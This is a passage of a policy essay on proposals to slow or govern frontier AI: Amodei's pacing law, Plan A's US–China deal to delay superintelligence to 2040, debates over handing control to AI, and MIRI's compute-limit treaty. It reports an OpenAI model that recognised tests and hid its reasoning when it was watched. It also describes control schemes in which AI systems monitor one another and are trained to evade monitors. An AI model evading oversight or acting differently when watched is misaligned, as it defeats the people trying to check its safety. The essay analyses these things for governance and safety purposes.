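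Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support for the plan. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. Trump refused to slow down, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to exclude China from the governance of AI. The companies therefore supported coordination in principle, but the later steps would also need the US and Chinese governments, which did not support it. Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that the others will struggle to catch up. If so, an agreement between those two would achieve much of the second step, if the US government allowed it.

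### Five principles in November

Amodei published the fourth essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law to slow it down. The law would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five principles:

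- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks when it starts training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model internally, as well as before general release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency, or outsiders that the government has approved, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its internal use or its training.
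- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The responsible authority could extend the wait.
- **Safety standards that rise with capability.** Once models reached a certain level, the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying them unless its safety and security had kept up.

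These rules cover training and internal use, so they fix the weakness in the airliner comparison. A company that discovered its model could replace its research staff would already have outside evaluators on site, so it could not easily keep the discovery secret. It would have to assess the risks of using the model, then wait two or three months before using it to develop a successor. Neither the White House Accord nor the September agreement with China would give governments that much time.

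Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Its effect depends on how fast AI research is going. Suppose each model helps to build the next, and work on the next begins only when the wait is over. The number of generations in a year is then 365 divided by the building time plus the wait, both in days:

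| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A company that takes six months to build each model would lose a quarter of its pace with a 60-day wait and a third with a 90-day one. In an intelligence explosion, where AI cut the building time to ten days, a 90-day wait would reduce the pace by nine-tenths. However fast the research became, a company could build no more than about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day one. Companies would therefore give up little if an explosion never came, which makes the rule easier to accept in advance.

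The wait would slow development less than the table suggests, because researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. It also limits how often AI improves, but not how much it improves each time. If one generation were a hundred times more capable than the last, four a year would be enough for people to lose control. The fifth principle would have to cover that risk, and somebody would have to decide what safety is adequate for each level of capability.

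### China, Congress and the critics

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China would catch up. Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would also block remote access to data centres from China and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures preserved the American lead, American companies would have time to be more careful. But the third step of his September plan needs China's cooperation, which these restrictions make harder to get.

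In the United States, he opposes using the new law to weaken other protections. States could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for damage caused by their carelessness. His position is firmer than the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have overridden some state laws.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, often to keep out competitors. Rich companies could more easily afford the audits and resident evaluators. However, the proposal applies only to companies close to the frontier, and the compulsory wait would slow the leading company most, which many people think is Anthropic.

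Others consider the plan too weak. Representative Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Mowshowitz supports the principles in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that risk reports would have much effect unless somebody independent decided what they must contain and whether they were good enough. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another for its own use.

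### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for Congress or its competitors. It has admitted embedded evaluators and begun to assess the risks of training and using models internally. It has postponed pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. Meanwhile, it is strengthening protection against theft and improving the model's alignment, and it says it will wait longer if this work is unfinished. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

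Anthropic is also testing a waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. At today's pace, the wait slows development very little, as the table shows, but it gives Anthropic's researchers some time to examine the model and practice following the rule.

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The article accepts that the delay happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because work on alignment, security and safety is exempt and the company decides which projects qualify. The line can be unclear, since a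 method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might also make it a better researcher.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, but Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is showing them everything an employee would see, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Companies that withhold some records from evaluators they invited are even less likely to show those records to evaluators working for a foreign government.

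Competition also limits what a careful company can do. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that each week of delay gives rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Amodei welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord but argues that one company's withdrawal would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's record supports his case for a law, since the company promised to halt if it could not control the risks and later withdrew the promise. He now says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which is much the same promise but leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

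### The quarrel over a handover

Slowing development postpones the question of who will be in charge but does not answer it. Dean Ball, the policy writer who expects AI research to be automated out of public view, thinks many people in the industry already expect AI systems to take charge but prefer not to discuss it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from his lecture at Harvard and published as his personal view, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Once most companies have done the same, people no longer run the economy, even though nobody decided that this should happen. Ball does not welcome this outcome, and he calls the expectation of it the silent consensus.

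On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post against handing society over to superintelligence. He found it hard to imagine that people could keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only thing left to work on, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In a second post he said that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to use the vast majority of their compute to serve people rather than for self-improvement. This limit would be useful if a company published the share of compute it used to serve people and let someone check it.

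Three days later, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that rival executives were objecting to the idea that humanity should give superintelligent systems some of its decision-making power. Her sources said this view was common inside Anthropic. Altman had already said that losing "all agency and control and voice" in exchange for a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch". According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

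Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he argued, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. He also complained about chief executives who repeat that AI should be "just a tool" but build the same products as everyone else.

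Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei, Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI's Superalignment team, has also disavowed the silent consensus.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks sound different. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. In February 2026 he told The New York Times that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The 2024 remark was a prediction, which need not mean he wanted it to come true. The February remark can fit the distinction he drew in his November post between AI that governs people, which he firmly opposes, and AI that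 does particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he has mixed feelings about.

This distinction does not answer Ball, however. In his example, each company gives up one job after another to AI for good commercial reasons, and people gradually lose control without anyone handing over a government. This process can go far. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Amodei comes closer to an answer when he says that AI's role in some jobs may need limits even though it could do them. He does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision, and he would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI that put people out of work too quickly.

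### The case for letting AI decide

The simplest argument for handing decisions to AI is speed. A company or country that waits for a committee will lose to competitors or enemies that let AI decide in seconds. This helps explain why a handover might happen, but it is a weak reason to want one. If everyone would prefer to keep people in charge and only competition prevents it, they would all be better off with an enforceable agreement to do so.

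The argument that AI should make decisions because it would make them better is harder to dismiss. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people will be unable to control sufficiently capable systems, so one of the main strategies is to let AI handle the risks of AI. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building safer successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. As a precaution, developers would defer to systems only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety research and strategy. Deference would go well only if those systems were good at the job and not secretly working against people. A doctor choosing between two treatments might reasonably follow a system that is right more often, but she would want to see its record first, and no AI system has a record of managing a transition to superintelligence.

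A handover might also protect people from one another. Tyrants have needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. An obedient AGI could replace them all, leaving nobody to refuse. An AI system with good values and the final say could refuse a tyrant's orders. But somebody has to give the system its values before it takes over, and at present that would be a company. If Anthropic trained the AI that governed a country, Anthropic would have had more influence over the country than its voters did. Amodei condemns this in his January essay and says his objection to AI companies seizing power also covers a company that then gives the power to its AI.

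An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon took a resigned view, remarking that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever they set out to do. This may fairly describe how companies behave, but the law can change that behaviour, as it did when it stopped companies from dumping waste in rivers.

### The case for keeping people in charge

Amodei's objection about legitimacy would hold even if the AI were wise and kind. People are entitled to a say in what their government does and to replace it when they want to. A benevolent AI could consult them, but if it had the final say, they could not remove it when they disagreed. A handover may therefore be impossible to reverse, unlike almost any other policy.

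Self-rule also matters because it gives people agency. Wang wants technology to give people "greater agency and empowerment", and Amodei expects people to want to keep doing some things themselves even when AI does them better. Most parents would not let a system raise their children just because it made slightly better decisions, and a society might feel the same about making its laws.

The most urgent objection is that nobody can yet tell whether a very capable AI shares human aims. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no plan yet to ensure that an AI surpassing human abilities would obey its creators. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Testing does not settle the matter. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra identified that it was being tested around half the time, and wrote down much less of its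 reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. On that evidence, a government that gave a similar but more capable system the final say would be gambling on its aims.

Better methods could eventually weaken this objection. The objection about legitimacy would remain, so supporters of a handover would still need people's consent, and no company has proposed a way to ask for it. Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, goes furthest by scheduling a handover for 2040.

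### How people would stay in control

Most of these executives say people should remain in charge. None of the companies has explained in any detail how this would work once AI is far more capable than its supervisors.

Microsoft has written the clearest rules for its models. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. If the models followed the code, it would matter a great deal in an emergency. But a dictator can also control a model that accepts every shutdown order, so a society would still need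 rules on who may give the orders.

Mowshowitz summarises a more technical idea from Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Trustworthy AI systems would monitor the others and stay ahead of any that turned out to be misaligned, so that none of those became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak accepts that companies are not on course to achieve this. His idea also depends on limiting how fast AI improves, and he has no good method for that, though Amodei's waiting period might serve as a first attempt.

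Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* gives some idea of how hard supervision would be. It measures superintelligence against tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. In that time, 20,000 experts would produce 200,000 years of work, and a reviewer who checked a year's work every day would need almost 550 years to get through it. People would therefore have to rely on summaries, samples and other AI systems, and would be in control only as far as these were honest.

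*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that does not come from any company, imagines the result. A woman named Alice owns a company that a superintelligence runs. She cannot understand the details of what it does, but she is still meaningfully in control of it. The essay deliberately leaves open how anyone would reach this goal. People do control things they don't understand. A minister who knows no medicine can run a health service by relying on doctors who disagree with each other, journalists, and patients who complain. A society with superintelligence would need equivalents that were not all copies of the same model.

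Amodei's fullest answer is that AI should be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", with some decisions for society and others for government. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested that AI could help citizens find common ground while leaving the decisions to them. This is an attractive role for AI, but he compared the ordinary democratic process to Treebeard. A parliament that takes a year to debate a law would have to govern systems that go through several generations in that time. His speed limit would help with this more than anything else he has proposed, which is a good reason to treat pacing as part of a plan for the time after AGI as well as a safety measure. Mowshowitz concludes that, for now, there is no plan.

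### The companies' answers to the five questions

1. Under Amodei's proposed law, a large rise in a model's capability would start a waiting period, whether or not anyone called the model AGI. Somebody would have to measure the rise, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to confirm it.
2. Companies would decide first, and a government authority could block training, internal use or release. In the longer run Amodei wants democratic control and Microsoft wants its models to obey people, but neither has explained which people would have the final say over a superintelligence.
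3. Development would continue more slowly. Amodei rejects a pause but would limit how soon each model can help to build the next. Wang wants the industry to leave its default path without having said how far it should go.
4. Anthropic has proposed wage insurance, tax incentives, a larger safety net and capital accounts for Americans affected by AI, in addition to the 5% of its shares that it has pledged to a public benefit fund. Amodei would keep the best chips away from China.
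5. Anthropic's present measures bind only Anthropic. The proposed law would bind American companies near the frontier, with resident evaluators to check on them. Chinese companies would face export controls until the two governments agreed on something better.

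## Plan A: a proposed US–China deal to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would start with an agreement with China, which Amodei left for the last step of his plan. Its *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", came out in July 2026 and is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

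The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended with AI either killing everyone or leaving a tiny group permanently in power. Plan A is a recommendation, which its authors call the least bad plan they know of. The six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable when someone thinks through what would happen if people followed them, and that writing a detailed story is a way to find out.

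### The president's options

Little changes in the story until the end of 2028. AI companies grow richer, Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI becomes the main issue in the presidential election. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo goes through the options that the winner faces:

- Under Plan D, the default, companies automate AI research as fast as they can, and the government puts AI in charge of more and more of its military.
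- Under Plan C, the United States adds some safety rules, but none that would cost it more than a few months, because it still means to beat China.
- Plan B is Plan C with sabotage of Chinese AI to gain extra time.
- Under Plan S, everyone stops making AI more capable.
- Under Plan A, the two countries make a deal that lets development continue slowly.

In the sketches of Plans B, C and D, the United States tries to negotiate with China but fails because it refuses to let China verify US compliance. The Trump administration's hostility to global governance suggests that a real negotiation could fail for the same reason.

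Plan A has four principles, roughly in order of importance:

1. Buy time. Both countries ban an intelligence explosion, and AI improves at about the pace of recent decades.
2. Open up research. Companies publish how they train their most capable models, including the methods they use for alignment.
3. Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach a similar level, so that nobody has a monopoly.
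4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the data centres they built under it.

Kokotajlo thinks slower, more open research would by itself let other companies catch up. The reversibility principle addresses a danger the deal creates. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if they started racing again, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped.

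### From the deal to expert-level AI

In Plan A, the US and China make their deal in 2029. Each declares its data centres, and the world stops training new models while people go on using the existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which the two countries raise together. There is no world regulator. Each government regulates its own companies, but everyone can see what the others are doing. Within a year or two, most major countries have joined the group, which is called the Consortium.

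The openness does not extend to data centres that serve customers or to the weights of companies' models. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors' reasons for keeping weights secret: terrorists could easily strip the safeguards from a published model, and a secret project could use it to start an intelligence explosion. The authors expect that, at full speed, AI would go from outperforming top experts to superintelligence in only two months, so a single stolen model could undo the slowdown.

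Under Plan A, the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities in the mid-2030s. By then, AI is as good as the best human experts in practically every profession, and it is cheaper and faster. Companies can make as many copies as the rules on chips allow, but nobody may build anything substantially smarter until researchers have worked out how to align it.

### Counting the chips

The deal has to work even if each side tries to cheat. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how it might. Scott Alexander is a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors.

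New chips would be easier to control than older ones, because the few companies and factories that make them are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of the two. Both governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to watch. Inspectors would trace older chips through the makers' sales records. Most older chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, which makes them hard to hide. The chips would then go to licensed sites, where inspectors from the other country could install and check monitoring equipment.

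Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of this equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars, after which it would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap by the industry's standards, but the equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander thinks it could be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an independent study that makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, estimates that checks on data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. A president who ordered the equipment only after deciding on a deal might therefore get it too late to delay superintelligence.

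*Plan A* estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's AI compute. China has about 15% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, according to the UN Panel, so the 1.5% of the world's chips that inspectors could miss is roughly a tenth of China's, or 200,000 H100s. Even if inspectors found every legal chip, they would have to find about seven in ten of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%.

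### What a hidden 1.5% could do

If China hid 1.5% of the world's chips for a secret military project, the open projects would have the other 98.5%, or 66 times as many. A job that would take all the open chips a month would take the hidden ones five and a half years. The secret project couldn't buy more chips because the factories would be under inspection, so the gap would widen. If the open stock doubled every year, it would be about 2,100 times as large as the hidden one after five years.

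This is why Plan A calls for countries to build so many data centres during a slowdown. A secret project that falls further behind every year offers little military advantage, but it can still become dangerous because better software lets the same chips do more. The table shows how long it would take the hidden chips to do as much as all the open ones could at the start of the deal, assuming the project keeps up with the best software.

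| How much more the same chips can do each year | Years until the hidden project catches up with the starting point |
|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 3.0 |
| 2 times as much | 6.0 |
| 1.5 times as much | 10.3 |
| 1.25 times as much | 18.8 |

The top row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate that the cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. This row is probably too pessimistic, since some of that fall presumably comes from better chips. Alexander reports Plan A's own calculation that a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. By the table's simple measure, a decade of safety requires software to improve by no more than about 50% a year.

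Plan A is intended to hold back software and let most progress come from additional chips. Its openness principle works against this, because a secret project can read published research too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement instead wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods, because somebody might discover one efficient enough to run superintelligence on modest hardware. A co-author replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but was open to it if the political will appeared. Another participant noted that even under a ban, both governments would know the method, and either could use it secretly. Inspecting large data centres would not prevent this, because the method would need only modest hardware.

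### Why about ten years

A slower schedule would give researchers more time, but Alexander gives three reasons not to take fifty years. First, treaties break down. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Second, the hidden project gets more dangerous with time. Third, chips and software will improve until a university's computers can train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not monitor every computer that powerful.

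Kokotajlo said the group's modelling gave an optimum close to ten years, and ten is also a round number. He would take longer if alignment went badly or the pace of change frightened people, and go faster if the deal was about to collapse.

To make a collapse of the deal less dangerous, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips there to stop the Americans from taking them. China could do the same to the American sites in Mongolia. Each side could also hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips. Both arrangements are meant to return the world to its 2029 level of compute without either country bombing the other.

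Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the plan, calls the extra compute "dry tinder" because, if the destruction failed, a renewed race would go faster than if the deal had never existed. Larsen accepts that building so much compute is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspection works and the destruction is reliable. He has also said limiting the supply of chips, and worrying less about software, could be as good as the published version. Limiting chips would leave less to destroy, but it would give a secret project a larger share of the world's compute.

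### Aligning the experts

During the pause, expert-level AI systems do most of the research on aligning their successors. They could sabotage this research, so at first nobody trusts them. Systems from different companies monitor each other's work and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams train AI to evade the monitors, then fix the weaknesses it exposes. Data centres' outside connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives.

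With the AI contained, researchers have time to remove faulty tasks that reward cheating and to redesign models so that their reasoning is easier to read. Kokotajlo expects this to produce systems with a strong aversion to lying, though nobody could prove that they would never lie in a new situation. These systems would then look for a design that people could prove safe. He doubts that human researchers could find one in a decade, but considers it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do so in a few years. The pause would continue if they failed.

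### Giving AI control of the missiles

Under Plan A, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040, they would hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep running the "policy layer" themselves. A president would still decide tax and school policy, but if someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear strike, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse. This is meant to remove the dangers that come from people, such as war and the collapse of the deal itself.

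The layers are hard to separate because an AI that blocks illegitimate orders has to judge which orders are legitimate. That judgment is hardest when a country's own officials disagree, as in a disputed election. Amodei's objection to unelected AI government would apply here even if the AI played no part in tax policy.

The handover also leaves decisions about superintelligence to the AI systems. In the story they start an intelligence explosion soon after taking over, but Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the plot. If they judged that they needed until 2100 to be sure of doing it safely, he would let them wait.

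### A million dollars a year

Under Plan A, AI keeps spreading even as its improvement slows. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the scenario's figure of 60 million AI agents working continuously at 20 times human speed by about 2033. That is as much work as five billion people could do in 40-hour weeks. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% in a year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with about half today.

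At that point the countries limit growth to one doubling a year. They cap the number of chips and robots, and companies have to buy permits for them. One reason for the limit is to keep countries in balance. Alexander calculates that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years.

Most of the American permit fees go to a citizen's dividend for every adult. Accounts differ on its size:

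| Source | Start | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzinga | $45,000 in 2032 | $1 million | $10 million |
| *Introducing Plan A* | $25,000 in 2033 | $1.6 million | no figure |

*Buying Into the Singularity*, an interview with Larsen and his co-author Romeo Dean, also gives $1 million per person per year, rising to $10 million by 2040, so Benzinga's figures are probably current. Alexander's figures, also per person per year, may differ because he worked on earlier drafts.

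Paying a million dollars to each of about 270 million adults would cost $270 trillion, nearly nine times what the United States produces in a year today. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over three years, so the payment is arithmetically possible if the growth happens. OpenAI's suggested wealth fund would start at about $94 per person. The dividend's size depends almost entirely on the growth forecast, which most economists would reject, but a country could adopt the permit system without believing the forecast and pay out whatever the permits raised.

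The American government would pay the roughly four billion adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. These payments would transform the lives of the world's poorest people, but an American would get a hundred times as much.

### The odds

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Multiplying the first estimate by the remaining 85% gives roughly a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

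He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues, and he does not expect the world to solve the problem in time.

### Whether China would sign

Alexander argues that the deal's enforced tie would suit China, which is behind in the race. China would also get to read the American companies' research. In return, the United States would keep its lead in compute. Kokotajlo calls sharing the research a serious concession to China, and is willing to adjust the terms if Americans find them too generous.

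The US lead in compute could be an obstacle to a deal. Chinese leaders already suspect that calls for a slowdown are a way to preserve American dominance, and Plan A would write one form of that dominance into the agreement. The argument also depends on China staying behind. If Chinese companies caught up by 2029, China would gain less from an enforced tie.

Kokotajlo cites the Second World War as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union planned a common campaign despite deep mistrust, and Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets throughout. He imagines hundreds of officials each from the United States and China in constant contact, and thinks the threat from AI could keep the two countries working together, as the war did for the Americans and Soviets. The comparison works only if both governments come to see AI as a common enemy, and at present each mainly sees the other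 as the threat.

### What an inspector cannot judge

Inspectors could verify that a company had published its training methods and stayed under the ceiling, but not that the result was safe. Under Plan A, if one country objected to the other's research, the two governments would discuss it and perhaps ban it. That leaves the hardest question, whether the research is safe, to negotiators who may disagree about the same experiment, especially if it has put one of their companies ahead.

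According to *AI 2040 Plan A*, the most worrying failure is a dangerous design that gets through all the safeguards. Kokotajlo answers that people can still recognise good work by an expert-level system, because human experts do the same kind of work. This is a good reason to pause at that level, but it helps less with the decision to end the pause, when people must judge whether AI is fit to hold powers that no system has held before. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the plan, a co-author conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. The co-author hopes that many people will make progress on this during years of working with human-level systems.

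### The assumption of a wise America

In the scenario, China and the other countries pursue their own interests, but Alexander admits that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat". Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the deal and find patriotic reasons for doing so, but it doesn't explain how a president would overcome their opposition. One reader of the announcement thought a government frightened enough to sign would simply take over the companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Another reader, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, suspected that much of the piece was too strange to persuade policymakers.

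Kokotajlo replies that the politics of AI can change quickly. The Trump administration used to condemn licensing as a Biden-era idea, but then ordered a halt to the deployment of Claude over fears that people could bypass its safeguards. He also told Axios that it is worth recommending the right thing even if the audience probably won't listen.

In August he told Lawfare that he regretted having nothing important happen in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because voters want this anyway and China is more likely to match rules that already exist. This would also slow Chinese companies, which build largely on American progress. One possible rule would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research, which would put a number on the limit that Zuckerberg proposed in November.

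Starting domestically would also help with the timing, because Kokotajlo's own median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the president in the story signs anything.

### If progress is slower than expected

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* praises the plan but suggests that it should say more about what happens if AI improves more slowly than the plan's authors expect. Kokotajlo's main reply is that predictions of stalled progress have a terrible record, since AI has overcome nearly every limit sceptics named, each within a couple of years. Alexander writes that if AI brings only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter much.

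Even if AI progressed too slowly to reach the plan's capability ceiling, the other rules would apply from the start. Companies that had to publish their methods would have less reason to invest in new ones, and inspectors would be guarding chips that posed no special danger. Slow progress would also disrupt the schedule, because the plan depends on expert-level AI to do the alignment research before the deal collapses. If AI took until 2045 to reach that level, the treaty might end before the research began.

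### Plan A's answers to the five questions

1. An American president's decision to seek a deal starts the plan, in 2029 in the story. There is no agreed threshold for that decision, though the later stages depend on capability: development pauses at expert level, and the handover waits until people are confident that AI is aligned.
2. National governments decide, with the United States and China in the lead and other countries having little say. From about 2040, AI would have the final word on coups and nuclear weapons, and would choose when to build superintelligence.
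3. Development goes on to superintelligence, about ten years later than it otherwise would, with a pause of several years on the way.
4. Permit fees pay for a dividend that is enormous in the United States and much smaller in most other countries. Everyone gets access to the models, but not to their weights.
5. The deal would bind the United States and China, then the rest of the Consortium. Inspectors, monitoring equipment and published research would show whether members were complying, and a country that broke the deal would lose its new data centres. No government has adopted it.

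## Four other designs: a halt, a joint project, wide shareholding and deterrence

Unlike Plan A, which combines many measures, four other designs each rest mainly on one idea: stop development well before superintelligence, build AGI as a joint project of several governments, let investors worldwide own it, or threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to win alone. No government has adopted any of the four as its plan.

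### A halt at less than a tenth of GPT-4

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published a draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. An Executive Council of the two governments would run the agreement and act only when both agreed. Below it, a technical body would track chips, approve training runs and update the rules, and either government could veto its decisions.

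The main limits count the calculations that go into training a model:

- Up to 10²² calculations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, inspectors monitor the run, and only methods on an official list are legal.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model at all.
- For models that already exist, the ceiling on further training is 10²³.

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The ceiling is less than a tenth of that. People could keep using today's AI, but companies could not build anything better.

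Outside monitored data centres, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at full capacity, these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations. But they would pass 10²² in about a week, so a small laboratory could secretly train medium-sized models that it should have reported. Inspectors would find and count the world's other chips much as in Plan A.

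Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability to a third every year. To stay equally effective, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate. After five years it would be a fifteenth of one chip, less computing power than an ordinary home computer has. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of normal progress.

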